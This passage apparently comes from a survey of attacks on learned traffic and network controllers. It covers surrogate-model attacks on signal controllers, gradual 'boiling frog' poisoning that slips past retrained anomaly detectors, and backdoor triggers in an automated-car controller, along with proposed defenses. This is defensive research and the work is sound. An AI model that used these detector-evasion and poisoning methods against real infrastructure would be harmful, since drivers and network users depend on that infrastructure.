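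Shortcuts can be easier to exploit. In the demand-pinning example, suppose the 50 units from place 1 to place 3 belong to an attacker. The network delivers all 200 units of honest traffic without them, but only 100 with them, because they take up room on two links. The attacker would have to know the threshold and strike when both links were nearly full.

Customer-facing traffic is much less steady than traffic between a provider's own data centres, and easier for outsiders to influence. Perry and colleagues found that customer-facing demands on Microsoft's network could exceed 100 times their average for extended stretches, partly because of sudden crowds of users. Outsiders can thus move individual demands far beyond the 71% needed for a sixfold failure, at least when many of them act at once, and a botnet could try to imitate such a crowd.

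The LENS and MetaOpt searches don't show how much traffic an attacker would need, because they can set every demand in the network, including those of honest users. A more useful test would keep recorded demand unchanged and let the attacker only add traffic, up to 1%, 5% or 20% of the total, from places an outsider could plausibly control. It would run over many intervals, so the controller could react, and measure how much honest traffic was lost. It would also compare this loss with the loss from an ordinary flood of the same size. If the chosen pattern did no more harm than the flood, the attacker would gain nothing from exploiting the controller. Running the test on DOTE and on demand pinning, with the same network and limits, would show which is easier to exploit.

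## What an attacker gains by learning how a controller responds

An outsider can watch a city's traffic signals, build a copy of the controller from what they see, and look for weaknesses in the copy. They usually can't run a search like LENS or MetaOpt on the signals themselves.

### Attacking a copy

In a surrogate attack, the attacker records the controller's inputs and decisions, then trains a model, the surrogate, to predict those decisions. They search for a false input that changes the surrogate's decision in a way that is useful to them. Then they send the same input to the real controller and hope that it reacts as the surrogate did.

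An attacker's copy of the controller, called a surrogate, can be useful even if it is quite inaccurate. Suppose a signal gives a green light to whichever of two roads has more reported cars, and the attacker can see only the north road. After a day of watching, they have seen that north nearly always gets a green with ten cars waiting and rarely gets one with three. With six cars, either result is possible, because the decision depends on the east road. A surrogate trained on these records will often be wrong about a queue of six. But it will still correctly predict that a longer reported queue makes a green more likely, and an attacker who wants a green needs to know little else.

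### The Cologne junction

Saleh and colleagues tested how useful such a copy is, using the simulated junction in Cologne. Their roadside attacker sees only four of the controller's sixteen inputs and the lights the controller picks. They trained the attacker's copy on two simulated runs of normal traffic. It predicted 79% of the controller's decisions correctly, compared with 99% for a copy given all sixteen inputs.

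Before each decision, the attack program tests false queue lengths on the surrogate. It adjusts them ten times, each time to reduce the likelihood of the decision the controller would make from the true queue lengths. It limits the result to what the attacker could actually report, which is extra cars on their own two lanes, up to a cap.

With a cap of ten cars per lane, an attacker whose surrogate used only a quarter of the inputs raised the average wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.4, and one whose surrogate used all of them raised it to 16.7. With a cap of twenty, the average waits were 27.2 and 26.7 seconds, respectively. Hiding three quarters of the inputs from the attacker therefore gave the junction almost no protection.

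Saleh and colleagues then compared attackers who knew much less or much more, all with the cap of ten:

| Attacker | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No attack | about 5 s |
| Adds a random number of cars | 10 s |
| Uses the surrogate with the partial view | 15 to 16 s |
| Always reports the maximum | 17 s |
| Has full access to the controller's weights | 17 s |
| Has full access and can change any input, up or down | 56 s |

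An attacker who always reports ten extra cars does as much damage as one who has the controller's weights, and needs neither a surrogate nor records. This is because the attacker can falsify only queue lengths, and the controller tends to give longer queues more green time. The most damaging false report is therefore usually the largest, and the search on the surrogate mostly raises both queue lengths to the cap.

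Random additions did less damage, perhaps only because they add fewer cars. With a cap of twenty, they raised the average wait to 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always reporting ten. If the random additions average about half the cap, both attackers invent a similar number of cars.

A more sophisticated method attacked only when the surrogate's output didn't clearly favor one of two light settings, which happened in about 4% of decisions. It failed to increase the average wait. Saleh and colleagues note that the method would need tuning for each junction.

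The study concludes that the danger comes from the reporting channel and not from the attacker's skill. That is convincing for an attacker who can only add cars to one road, but less clear for one who can raise or lower sixteen numbers, because the most harmful combination is then no longer obvious. The study did not test an attacker who had this ability but didn't know the weights, so it can't show how much of the 56 seconds depended on knowing them.

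### Disruption or a shorter wait

Even if the surrogate does not increase the damage, it might help an attacker direct that damage, which Saleh and colleagues argue is its real use. An attacker with a surrogate can choose between disrupting the junction and getting more green time for their own road, while one who always reports the maximum cannot. The attack using the surrogate also needed false reports for only 77% of decisions.

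The published results give only weak support for the claim about aims, because they don't compare the two aims side by side. They do give the waits on the attacker's own road and on the other three, again with a cap of ten:

| Attack | Wait on the attacker's road | Wait on the other roads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Random additions | 1.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Surrogate | 1.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Maximum report | 2.1 s | 18.3 s |

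A selfish driver would have done best with random additions, which halved the wait on their own road and required no knowledge of the controller. Using the surrogate saved half a second. A surrogate with a purely selfish aim might do better, but it would have to beat the 1.1 seconds from random additions to justify the effort.

The attacker's road had little to gain because it already had 46% of the green time. The surrogate attack raised this to 66%. The lights also changed less often, so the extra delay came from giving one road too much green rather than from time lost to yellow lights. A driver on a minor road with long waits might gain much more from the same attack.

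### Other controllers and larger networks

To check that they hadn't picked an unusually weak controller, Saleh and colleagues trained five more with the same method. The attack raised the average wait for these five from 5.4 seconds to 11.9, and none went above 13.3. The original controller was more vulnerable, at 15.4 seconds. All six were clearly vulnerable, but the attack added about 50% more delay to the original than to the others on average, although the reporting channel was identical. So the controller's rule matters to some extent, even when training differs only by chance.

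The attack also worked with 20% less traffic and with 20% more. In relative terms, it did the most harm when traffic was light, raising the average wait from 2.9 seconds to 10.8.

*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) studied another kind of learned signal controller, which receives reports from automated cars about the other vehicles their sensors detect. One fake car can report several others that don't exist, so an attacker may not need a separate identity for each. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning used its fake car to raise average delay by 62.5% in experiments that were presumably simulations.

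Nobody has yet shown what the Cologne attack would do in a network of junctions. A false queue at one signal alters the times at which real cars reach the next one. If the next signal receives genuine reports, it might adapt and absorb some of the disruption. But the road leading to it might also fill up with the cars that the first signal releases, which would spread the jam.

There has been no field trial either. In simulation, the attacker knows exactly which light setting the controller has picked. Saleh and colleagues don't assume that someone at the roadside could work this out by watching only their own light. A real attacker would also have to cope with lost messages, and engineers might have changed the timings since the surrogate was trained. These problems would matter less to an attacker who always reports the maximum, since that doesn't require observing anything.

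### Learning I-SIG from its broadcasts

The hand-written signal system I-SIG gives more reason to think that an attacker can benefit from learning how a controller responds. The original attack on I-SIG used one false car and relied on reading the system's source code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, asked what an attacker could do without the code.

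Such an attacker needs only a radio receiver to collect both the controller's inputs and its decisions, because the cars broadcast their reports and the junction broadcasts its signal timings. The team simulated 30 hours of traffic at a four-way junction and recorded 2,206 decisions. They used these to train decision trees, which are models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than nine cars are waiting.

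They also had to find out which features of the traffic I-SIG responds to. They listed six candidates, including queue length and the gaps between cars, and added them to the surrogate one at a time until its predictions stopped improving. It needed only two, the number of approaching cars and the time at which the last car would arrive. With these, the surrogate predicted the length of the first green to within about half a second on average. When the team let it run the junction in place of I-SIG, total delay rose by only 1.5%.

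They then used it to choose false reports. A single false car with a late arrival time raised total delay by 19%, and several raised it by 23%. In a longer draft under the same title, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) give the limit as ten. Extra cars add little because each one lengthens the green only slightly, whereas a single late car benefits from the last-vehicle advantage.

In Cologne the attacker had only one lie available, so learning how the controller responds couldn't help in choosing one. At I-SIG's junction the attacker could lie about the number of cars or their arrival times, and the surrogate showed that both mattered. Knowing about arrival times let the attacker do almost as much harm with one false car as with ten. However, the study doesn't include an uninformed attacker who always reports a slow, distant car. That attacker might have done just as well, and anyone who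 has read the earlier paper on I-SIG would already know to try this.

The 19% is far below the 66.7% in the original study's one-hour simulation. The two simulations used different junctions and traffic, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the source code. Part of the gap may come from the attackers' different goals. The original team looked for the false report that caused the most delay. Huang and colleagues looked for the one that changed the predicted signal timings most, because their surrogate predicts timings, not delay, and a large change in timings doesn't always cause much delay.

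They conclude that the attack can wipe out everything that I-SIG gains from connected cars. They estimate that I-SIG cuts delay by at most 16.33%, and a 19% increase from that reduced level brings delay back almost exactly to where it started. If I-SIG instead cuts delay by 26.6%, the figure from the earlier study, delay under attack would still be about 13% lower than without I-SIG.

False reports can't turn all the lights green at once. Huang and colleagues explain that separate hardware in the signal cabinet blocks conflicting greens and enforces a minimum and maximum time for each light.

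One suggested defense against copying the controller is to add random variation to the signal timings. This would make traffic slightly worse every day, whether or not anyone attacks, and would do nothing against someone who simply reports the longest queue allowed.

### Drivers who collude

Gaming, unlike sabotage, raises the question of what happens when many people do it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2021), Qu, Tang and Ma simulated groups of vehicles that learned by trial and error to send coordinated false information to a learned signal controller. The colluding vehicles cut their own total travel time without access to the controller's weights. The effect weakened as the group grew.

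A simple queue shows why the gains should shrink. Imagine a junction that serves one car at a time and always lets colluders go first. Let ρ be the share of the junction's capacity that traffic uses, and f the share of cars that collude. If cars arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives

colluder's wait / normal wait = (1 − ρ) / (1 − fρ)

For a junction at 80% of capacity with a normal wait of 60 seconds, the waits are:

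| Share of cars colluding | Colluder's wait | Honest driver's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 s | 65 s |
| 50% | 20 s | 100 s |
| 90% | 43 s | 214 s |
| 100% | 60 s | (none left) |

Colluders save time only by taking it from honest drivers. As more drivers join, each colluder has fewer honest drivers to overtake and more colluders to wait behind, so the gain shrinks and disappears once everyone colludes. The remaining honest drivers face longer delays as the group grows, which gives them a strong reason to join.

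Colluders would gain less than this on a real road, because they can't overtake the honest cars ahead of them in the same lane, and colluders on crossing roads compete for the same green light. Gaming in the queue also only moves delay from one driver to another, whereas in Cologne it created a good deal of new delay. The surrogate attack there saved drivers on the attacker's road an average of half a second each, while drivers on the other roads lost an average of nearly 12 seconds.

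### Ride-hailing drivers and surge prices

There are no well-documented cases of drivers gaming a learned traffic signal with false reports, but ride-hailing drivers have gamed a similar system. Uber and Lyft add a surge fee to fares when too few drivers are available, partly to attract more drivers to the area. In May 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA how they triggered this fee. One driver said they all switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed, waited for the fare to rise by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then switched them back on (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*). The drivers said they did it because their pay no longer covered their expenses.

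Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said drivers could lose their accounts.

In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues looked for traces of this in about 28 million Uber price estimates, which they collected for 137 routes around the world in June 2019. At Reagan National, short surges came one after another through the evening, with no apparent link to the number of seats on arriving planes. This pattern fits an artificial shortage better than a rush of passengers. It fits the driver's account less well, because surges timed to landings should track the arrivals. But by then WJLA's report was public and Uber had capped the surge fee, so the drivers may have changed their timing.

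The team found similar price patterns in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. They caution that these patterns don't prove drivers caused all of those surges.

They also worked out when a driver earns more by logging off, using a game with two drivers and an average of D customers, where D is between 1 and 2. The surge fee grows with the share of customers who have no driver online. If only one driver logs off, the other is sure of a customer, and the one who logged off gets whatever demand is left. The table uses their formulas to show one driver's expected earnings with a $15 base fare, assuming that higher prices don't deter customers.

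| Customers, maximum surge fee | Both stay on | I log off, the other stays on | I stay on, the other logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1.5, $6 | $11.25 | $8.50 | $17.00 | $15.75 |
| D = 1.5, $12 | $11.25 | $9.50 | $19.00 | $20.25 |
| D = 1.8, $12 | $13.50 | $16.27 | $20.33 | $24.30 |

In the top row, both drivers would earn more by logging off together, but each earns even more by staying on while the other logs off, so the plan fails. With a maximum fee of $12, neither wants to log back on once both are off, but neither wants to log off first. They need to trust each other, which is easier for drivers who wait in the same airport car park. In the bottom row, there are so many customers that each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does.

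In this example, lowering the maximum fee makes logging off unprofitable when D is 1.5. With 1.8 customers, logging off is still profitable at a maximum of $6. Schröder and colleagues argue that caps are not an effective response in general. They suggest giving passengers alternatives, such as better public transport, so that drivers who log off risk losing the customer.

The drivers sent no false reports, since their apps really were off. They didn't need a surrogate model, because they had learned from everyday experience how prices responded. Wide collusion also worked differently than at a junction. The extra money came from passengers, not from other drivers, so each driver who joined the group made the surge larger for everyone in it.

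Drivers may soon have less need to guess how platforms work, because an EU directive that member states must put into law by December 2026 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated how 500 drivers in Manhattan might use that information. A large language model controlled each driver and was told to maximise that driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to areas that needed more drivers.

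The drivers turned down about 80% of these offers when they didn't know the rules behind them, and about 25% when they did. Explaining the rules cost the platform 3.7% of its profit if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost customers, but didn't change its profit if it sent them where it forecast demand.

When only some drivers used an AI model and the rest did as the platform asked, the choice of policy also determined how much the AI-guided drivers gained at the other drivers' expense. They mostly took fares from the others under the policy that reacted to lost customers, but under the forecasting policy they mostly served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride. However, the simulated drivers kept no memory from one decision to the next, so they could not learn to work together as the drivers at Reagan National did.

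## Whether retraining lets an attacker corrupt the history

The attacks on the Cologne junction and on I-SIG leave the controller's rule unchanged, but if engineers retrain a controller on recent traffic, false data can change the rule.

Operators have good reason to retrain. A new housing estate or popular app can change traffic permanently, and a model fitted to last year's records may then manage it badly. DOTE, for example, did worse on demand matrices unlike its training data. But retraining treats recent traffic as normal, whether honest users or an attacker caused it.

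### A limit that follows the traffic

Suppose a detector flags any traffic above 1.5 times last week's average. Legitimate traffic averages 100, so the limit is 150. An attacker wants to send a surge that takes the total to 300, which would set off the alarm today. So they first send junk traffic for three weeks, raising the total each week to 1.4 times the previous week's.

| Week | Honest traffic | Attacker's traffic | Total | Limit for the following week |
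|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 210 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 196 | 294 |
| 3 | 100 | 174 | 274 | 412 |

The total never exceeds the limit in force that week, and in week four the surge of 300 passes easily.

This attack requires so much traffic that by the third week the attacker is sending more than all the honest users combined. A slower attack, growing 10% a week, would take eight weeks and nearly 50% more junk traffic in total, because the average still has to reach 200 before a surge of 300 can pass.

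### The detector in the ANTIDOTE study

A more sophisticated detector can be much easier to corrupt. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned one that looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to overwhelm it. The detector raises alarms rather than steering traffic, but operators have to retrain it regularly, as they would a learned controller.

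The team used recordings from Abilene, a US research backbone with 12 sites. For about six months in 2004, the network's operators logged the load on 54 links every five minutes. Each set of readings can be treated as a point with 54 coordinates. Because links tend to get busy and quiet together, most of the variation among these points lies along about four directions.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds those directions. It picks the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The detector treats movement along the first four as normal, and raises an alarm when

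‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here x is the current set of link loads, c is their average, and Q is a threshold. P removes the part of the difference between x and c that lies along the four normal directions, leaving the residual.

Suppose the loads on two links, A and B, always rise and fall together, each with a standard deviation of 10. Plotted against each other, the loads form a diagonal line, which PCA finds. A surge of 60 on link A alone leaves a residual, or distance from the line, of about 42.

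Now suppose an attacker spends the training week sending traffic over A in irregular bursts, with a standard deviation of 20. A then varies far more than B, so the line that PCA finds tilts towards A. The same surge of 60 leaves a residual of only about 14, because the detector now treats large swings on A as normal.

### One week of poisoning

The attacker in the study controls traffic entering the network at one site. They can add junk traffic, which the team calls chaff, but cannot delay or drop other people's packets or falsify the load readings. The attacker sends the chaff along the route that the later flood will take.

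The team compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the load on their own entry link and adds chaff only when it is above average, adding more the busier it gets. This exaggerates existing peaks, so a given amount of chaff creates more variation. A globally informed attacker knows the load on every link, including future loads. Nobody could know that much, but the case helps show how bad the attack could get.

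The experiments trained the detector on one week of recorded traffic and tested it on the next, adding a simulated flood to each of the 144 routes in each five-minute interval. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% with the locally informed attacker and 38% with the globally informed one. An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported a slightly smaller effect, with missed floods rising from 4% to 24%.

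Local knowledge was so useful because even the attacker with full knowledge did best by putting chaff only on the target route. Knowing about the rest of the network helped mainly with timing.

These figures are averages over all routes. Poisoning let attackers choose their target. Before poisoning, only the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were especially easy to attack unnoticed, so an attacker with another target would probably have failed.

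### Raising the chaff slowly

In the second attack, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker adds more chaff each week. The operator retrains the detector weekly on the previous week's traffic, after deleting every interval that the current detector flags. Deleting these intervals is a sensible precaution, but the current detector may already be poisoned.

When the attacker increased traffic on the target links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The precaution did little, since the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff on the slower schedules. On the fastest schedule, it rejected more at first, but its rejection rate fell to about 5% after roughly a month.

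An attacker who poisoned the data in a single week had to increase traffic by 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods. Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so the gradual attack is stealthier but needs almost as large an increase overall.

The multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same each week. The team had tried the real six-month recording, but its traffic changed so much that the detector often worked poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The simulation tests the detector on steady traffic, where it works best, but it can't show how much an attacker would add to the errors that ordinary changes in traffic already cause.

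### A version that is harder to poison

ANTIDOTE is the team's replacement for the original detector. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, and because variance squares each distance from the average, a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE measures spread by the median absolute deviation instead:

MAD = median of |r − median(r)|

The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 36 but the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to corrupt about half of the readings to push the MAD as far as they like.

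ANTIDOTE searches for the directions with the greatest spread by this measure. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, because robust directions would be of little use if chaff could raise the threshold.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector. Under a week of locally informed poisoning, it missed about half as many floods as the original did. But when the poisoning added 10% extra traffic, ANTIDOTE still missed roughly 14% of floods, almost four times the original detector's miss rate on clean data.

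ANTIDOTE did better against gradual poisoning. With chaff growing by 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than half. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the attack peaked after a few weeks and then weakened, because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the chaff as abnormal and left it out of the next round of training.

These results probably overstate how well ANTIDOTE resists attack. The team designed its strongest attack to exploit ordinary PCA, and that attack was the weakest of the three against ANTIDOTE. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would design the chaff differently, and the team left the worst case as an open question.

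### A frog that would not boil

Gradual poisoning doesn't work on every detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems that keep training while in use. These detectors are autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their input, and they raise an alarm when the reproduction differs too much from the original. The attacker feeds in a series of signals, each a little closer to the one they want the detector to accept.

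In tests on synthetic signals, the poisoning worked for small attacks. For larger ones, the attacker could not finish the poisoning without setting off an alarm, either on one of the poisoned signals or on a clean sample kept for checking. Learning to reproduce the attack signal made the detector worse at reproducing the normal one.

A clean sample would not protect the detector with the moving limit, because ordinary traffic of 100 is below both a limit of 150 and a limit of 412. To notice that this detector had become too tolerant, an operator would also have to replay a surge that should trigger it.

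### Controllers on the road

Experiments on traffic controllers that keep retraining in service are much harder to find than experiments on detectors, and some work described as poisoning does not involve retraining. *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach* (2021) describes a "slow poisoning" attack on a signal controller that sets green times from connected vehicles' reports. The attacker adds fake vehicles gradually to avoid a suspicious jump in numbers, and makes them follow normal driving rules. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the fake vehicles change the controller's live input but not its rule for setting green times.

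*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) concerns training data for road-traffic systems. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker chooses the model they want the operator to end up with, then alters the training data to steer the result towards it. This goal is more precise than making the system perform badly, and it could suit someone who wants a lasting advantage on one road.

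A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning, in which the attacker prepares the training data so that the controller behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Stop-and-Go*, planted backdoors in a learned controller that drives an automated car to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The triggers were particular combinations of speeds and positions among nearby vehicles. When one occurred in simulation, the car either caused a jam by braking and accelerating or crashed into the car in front. At other times, the controller lost at most 1% of its normal reward, so an ordinary performance test would probably miss the backdoor.

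To plant a backdoor like this, an attacker must be able to influence how the model is trained, which a supplier might be able to do but a passing driver would not. To trigger it, an attacker might only need to drive nearby in the right way.

### Why rewards make poisoning harder

A controller that keeps learning by reinforcement scores its own decisions, which makes its training data harder for an outsider to corrupt. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learned Systems Security* that in most research on poisoning, the attacker can change the labels or rewards in the training data directly. In a real learned system, the attacker usually controls only some inputs, and the system itself measures how well each decision worked. If a false report leads to a bad decision, the poor result can teach the system not to make that decision again.

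This protection depends on which data the controller uses to calculate its reward. A signal controller that measured its queues with buried detectors would learn that responding to phantom cars had made real drivers wait longer. If it instead calculated its reward from the radio messages that the attacker was falsifying, the attacker could make a bad decision look good by removing the phantom cars after the light changed.

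An attacker's influence also depends on the form of the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes attackers who can insert whole records from those who can only alter records that other people also influence. Spammers can insert whole records because they write entire emails that a filter trains on. The attacker on Abilene can only alter records, because each reading combines their chaff with everyone else's traffic. By the same test, invented cars on Waze are whole records, while each entry in a large network's demand matrix mixes the attacker's traffic with other people's.

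### Learned databases

Databases are a useful comparison because researchers have built working attacks on learned database indexes. A database uses an index to find the record for a given key, such as a customer number. The usual hand-written index, a B-tree, guarantees that the work per search grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys. A learned index instead estimates a record's position from a curve fitted to the keys. If customer numbers run evenly from 1 to 1,000,000, the curve can place number 500,000 about halfway through the file.

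ALEX is a learned index that adjusts its structure as users add keys. It is faster than traditional indexes on average but has no worst-case guarantee. Schuster and colleagues found that a carefully chosen series of keys makes ALEX's memory use grow exponentially. In their experiments, the attack crashed ALEX within seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and in about ten minutes on a server with 512 gigabytes.

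Like a road network, the database is shared by people who don't necessarily trust one another, and any user with permission to add records could carry out the attack. The attacker also has more control than they would on a road network, because they can choose the exact keys to add, and more lasting influence, because those keys stay in the index, whereas a burst of traffic soon ends.

Extra memory delayed the server's failure by only a few minutes. A limit on the worst case is a better remedy. PGM, another learned index, guarantees a limit on the work per operation, averaged over a long run. The nearest equivalent for a traffic controller would be a hard limit on how far retraining can change its decisions, whatever the new data contain.

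### When repeated retraining settles down

Honest users respond to learned systems as well, and there is a body of theory about what happens when they do. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model a designer who announces a decision rule and people who then change how they appear to it. A person whose true features are x presents features y, chosen to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

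where f(y) is the value of the decision they receive and c(x, y) is the cost of the change.

Suppose a network gives priority to any connection that scores at least 60 for its resemblance to a voice call. Users can raise their score, for example by padding packets, but each added point cancels out a tenth of the benefit they get from priority. Users with true scores between 50 and 60 will then disguise their traffic. If the designer knows this, they can raise the threshold to 70, so that a disguise is worthwhile only for users whose true score is above 60. The right connections get priority again, but real calls with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to inflate their scores to get it.

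Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, consider a designer who doesn't plan ahead like this and simply retrains whenever the data change. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to that model. Settings θ_S are stable if

θ_S = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ_S)

In other words, retraining on the data that the model itself brings about produces the same model again.

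They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. The proof needs a loss function with a single valley, which neural networks generally don't have, so it does not cover most learned controllers directly.

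For example, a navigation app might predict the delay on one road. When it predicts a longer delay, fewer drivers choose the road, so the actual delay is shorter. Suppose the actual delay in minutes is 30 − 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction, and the app's next prediction is the delay it just observed. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5. If drivers responded more strongly, so that the delay was 44 − 1.2θ, ε would be 1.2. Both versions have a stable point at 20 minutes.

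| Round of retraining | Prediction, mild response | Prediction, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 15.9 |

In the second version, each correction sends too many drivers to or away from the road, and the errors grow although everybody is honest.

Traffic can also flow poorly when the prediction is stable. Once the prediction settles at 20 minutes, it is accurate, but a different split of drivers between roads might have saved everyone time.

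### What a hostile attacker need not do

In these models, users respond predictably to the current rule. Strategic classification also assumes that each person wants a good decision for themselves and will put no more into getting it than it is worth to them. This describes a driver who wants a shorter wait reasonably well, but it poorly describes a saboteur, who may send weeks of chaff for no immediate benefit, or someone using hijacked computers whose owners bear the burden. A threshold of 70, set to deter self-interested users, would not deter either of these attackers.

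The theory of performative prediction is easier to apply to an attacker, because D(θ) can describe any fixed response to the model. In the moving-limit example, θ is last week's average. Honest traffic is 100 whatever the detector does, so ε is 0 and retraining settles immediately. The attacker raises traffic to 1.4θ, which makes ε 1.4, and the average grows until the links are full.

Retraining can converge to bad values. Suppose the attacker keeps the total at 60 + 0.8θ. The first week's traffic is 140, under the limit of 150, and later weeks also stay under their limits. Since ε is now 0.8, retraining converges, but to an average of 300 and a limit of 450. Checking that the model had stopped changing would not reveal the problem.

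An attacker can also change tactics from week to week, in which case there is no fixed D(θ). In strategic classification the designer moves first and the users respond, whereas in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (Pan and Zhu, 2022) the attacker moves first by falsifying the traffic conditions and demand predictions that a navigation service relies on. Drivers then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody expects to save time by changing route. The attacker observes the total delay, adjusts the false data and tries again.

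Pan and Zhu simulated a false-data attack during an evacuation on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls. The attacker learned to concentrate traffic on a few roads, leaving others underused. The false data affect live conditions, not a training set, so this isn't poisoning in the strict sense. But the simulation shows that drivers who adapt sensibly can make an attack worse, because honest drivers created the jam by following the best information they had.

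### How often to retrain

Retraining less often slows a gradual attack but leaves the system out of date for longer. The table shows this trade-off for the moving-limit detector, comparing four ways of setting the limit at 1.5 times a reference level. The attacker again keeps traffic at 1.4 times that level, with honest traffic steady at 100. The last column assumes no attacker and honest traffic that grows by 2% a week.

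| Reference level | Time before a surge of 300 passes | First false alarm from honest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's average, updated weekly | 3 weeks | Never |
| Last week's average, updated every 13 weeks | 39 weeks | Never |
| Average of all past traffic, starting with a year's records | About 245 weeks | Week 25 |
| Original average, never updated | Never | Week 21 |

Averaging over all past data holds off the attacker for nearly five years, but it handles growth in legitimate traffic hardly better than never updating. Updating every 13 weeks looks like a good compromise here, although the margin for legitimate fluctuations shrinks to 16% just before each update. The attacker then mainly has to wait rather than send a lot of traffic, because if they know which week's data the operator will use, they need to send chaff only in that week of each quarter.

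Deleting flagged data before retraining creates a similar dilemma. It slows poisoning and helped ANTIDOTE recover from the faster attacks. But if legitimate traffic doubles overnight because a large new customer has joined, the detector will flag the new traffic, delete it from the training data and go on flagging it indefinitely. Someone then has to decide whether the change is legitimate.

Some systems may not need frequent retraining. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu, their video bitrate algorithm, every day, but could not find any benefit from the daily updates when they ran it alongside versions trained months earlier for real Puffer viewers. An operator who gets the same result could retrain less often with little loss of performance, and would have more time to examine the data before using them. On Abilene, however, traffic changed so much that the original detector often performed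 badly even when retrained weekly.

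## Whether training on attacks makes learned systems robust

Defenders can use retraining too. In adversarial training, engineers attack their own system, label the attack inputs with the right answers and train the system on them. They are looking for weights that do well even on the worst input an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average over the data of [ max over d in C of loss(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

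Here θ is the model's weights, x is a recorded input and y is the right answer. As before, d is the attacker's change and C is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so engineers approximate it with the best attack they have. Training probably won't fix a weakness that this attack misses.

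Suppose a network gives priority to online games, which it recognises by the average gap between packets. Games have gaps of 20 to 40 milliseconds and downloads have gaps of 2 to 8, so ordinary training puts the dividing line halfway between them, at 14. One round of adversarial training has four steps:

1. The engineers generate attacks. If users can add up to 10 milliseconds to each gap, a download with gaps of 8 can stretch them to 18 and get priority.
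2. They add the stretched downloads to the data, labelled as downloads.
3. They retrain, and the dividing line moves to 19.
4. They attack again. No download can get past 18, so the attack fails.

If users could add 15 milliseconds, the gap for downloads could reach 23 milliseconds, which is also normal for a game. Wherever the classifier draws the line, some downloads will get priority or some games will lose it. More training can't fix this, and the classifier would need another measurement, such as packet size. Real classifiers use many measurements, but an attacker who fails with one can try another, so engineers usually repeat the round of attack and retraining several times.

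### Disguising traffic

Traffic classifiers are a good test of adversarial training because networks use them to assign priority and spot intrusions. Encryption hides packet contents, so the classifiers rely on packet sizes, directions and timing, all of which a sender can partly control.

In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) describe an operator that reserves a low-capacity fast path for real-time applications. To get an app onto the fast path, a developer could pad or delay some of its packets so that the classifier mistakes it for a video game. A compromised router could sabotage the fast path by doing the same to large amounts of other people's traffic until the path is full.

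As with delay, a sender can safely increase packet sizes but not reduce them, because shrinking packets may change how the connection behaves (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, *NetGuise*, 2026). The disguised traffic also has to remain useful. Delaying the packets of a voice call might make it look like web browsing, but the call would be unusable.

### Changing records and sending packets

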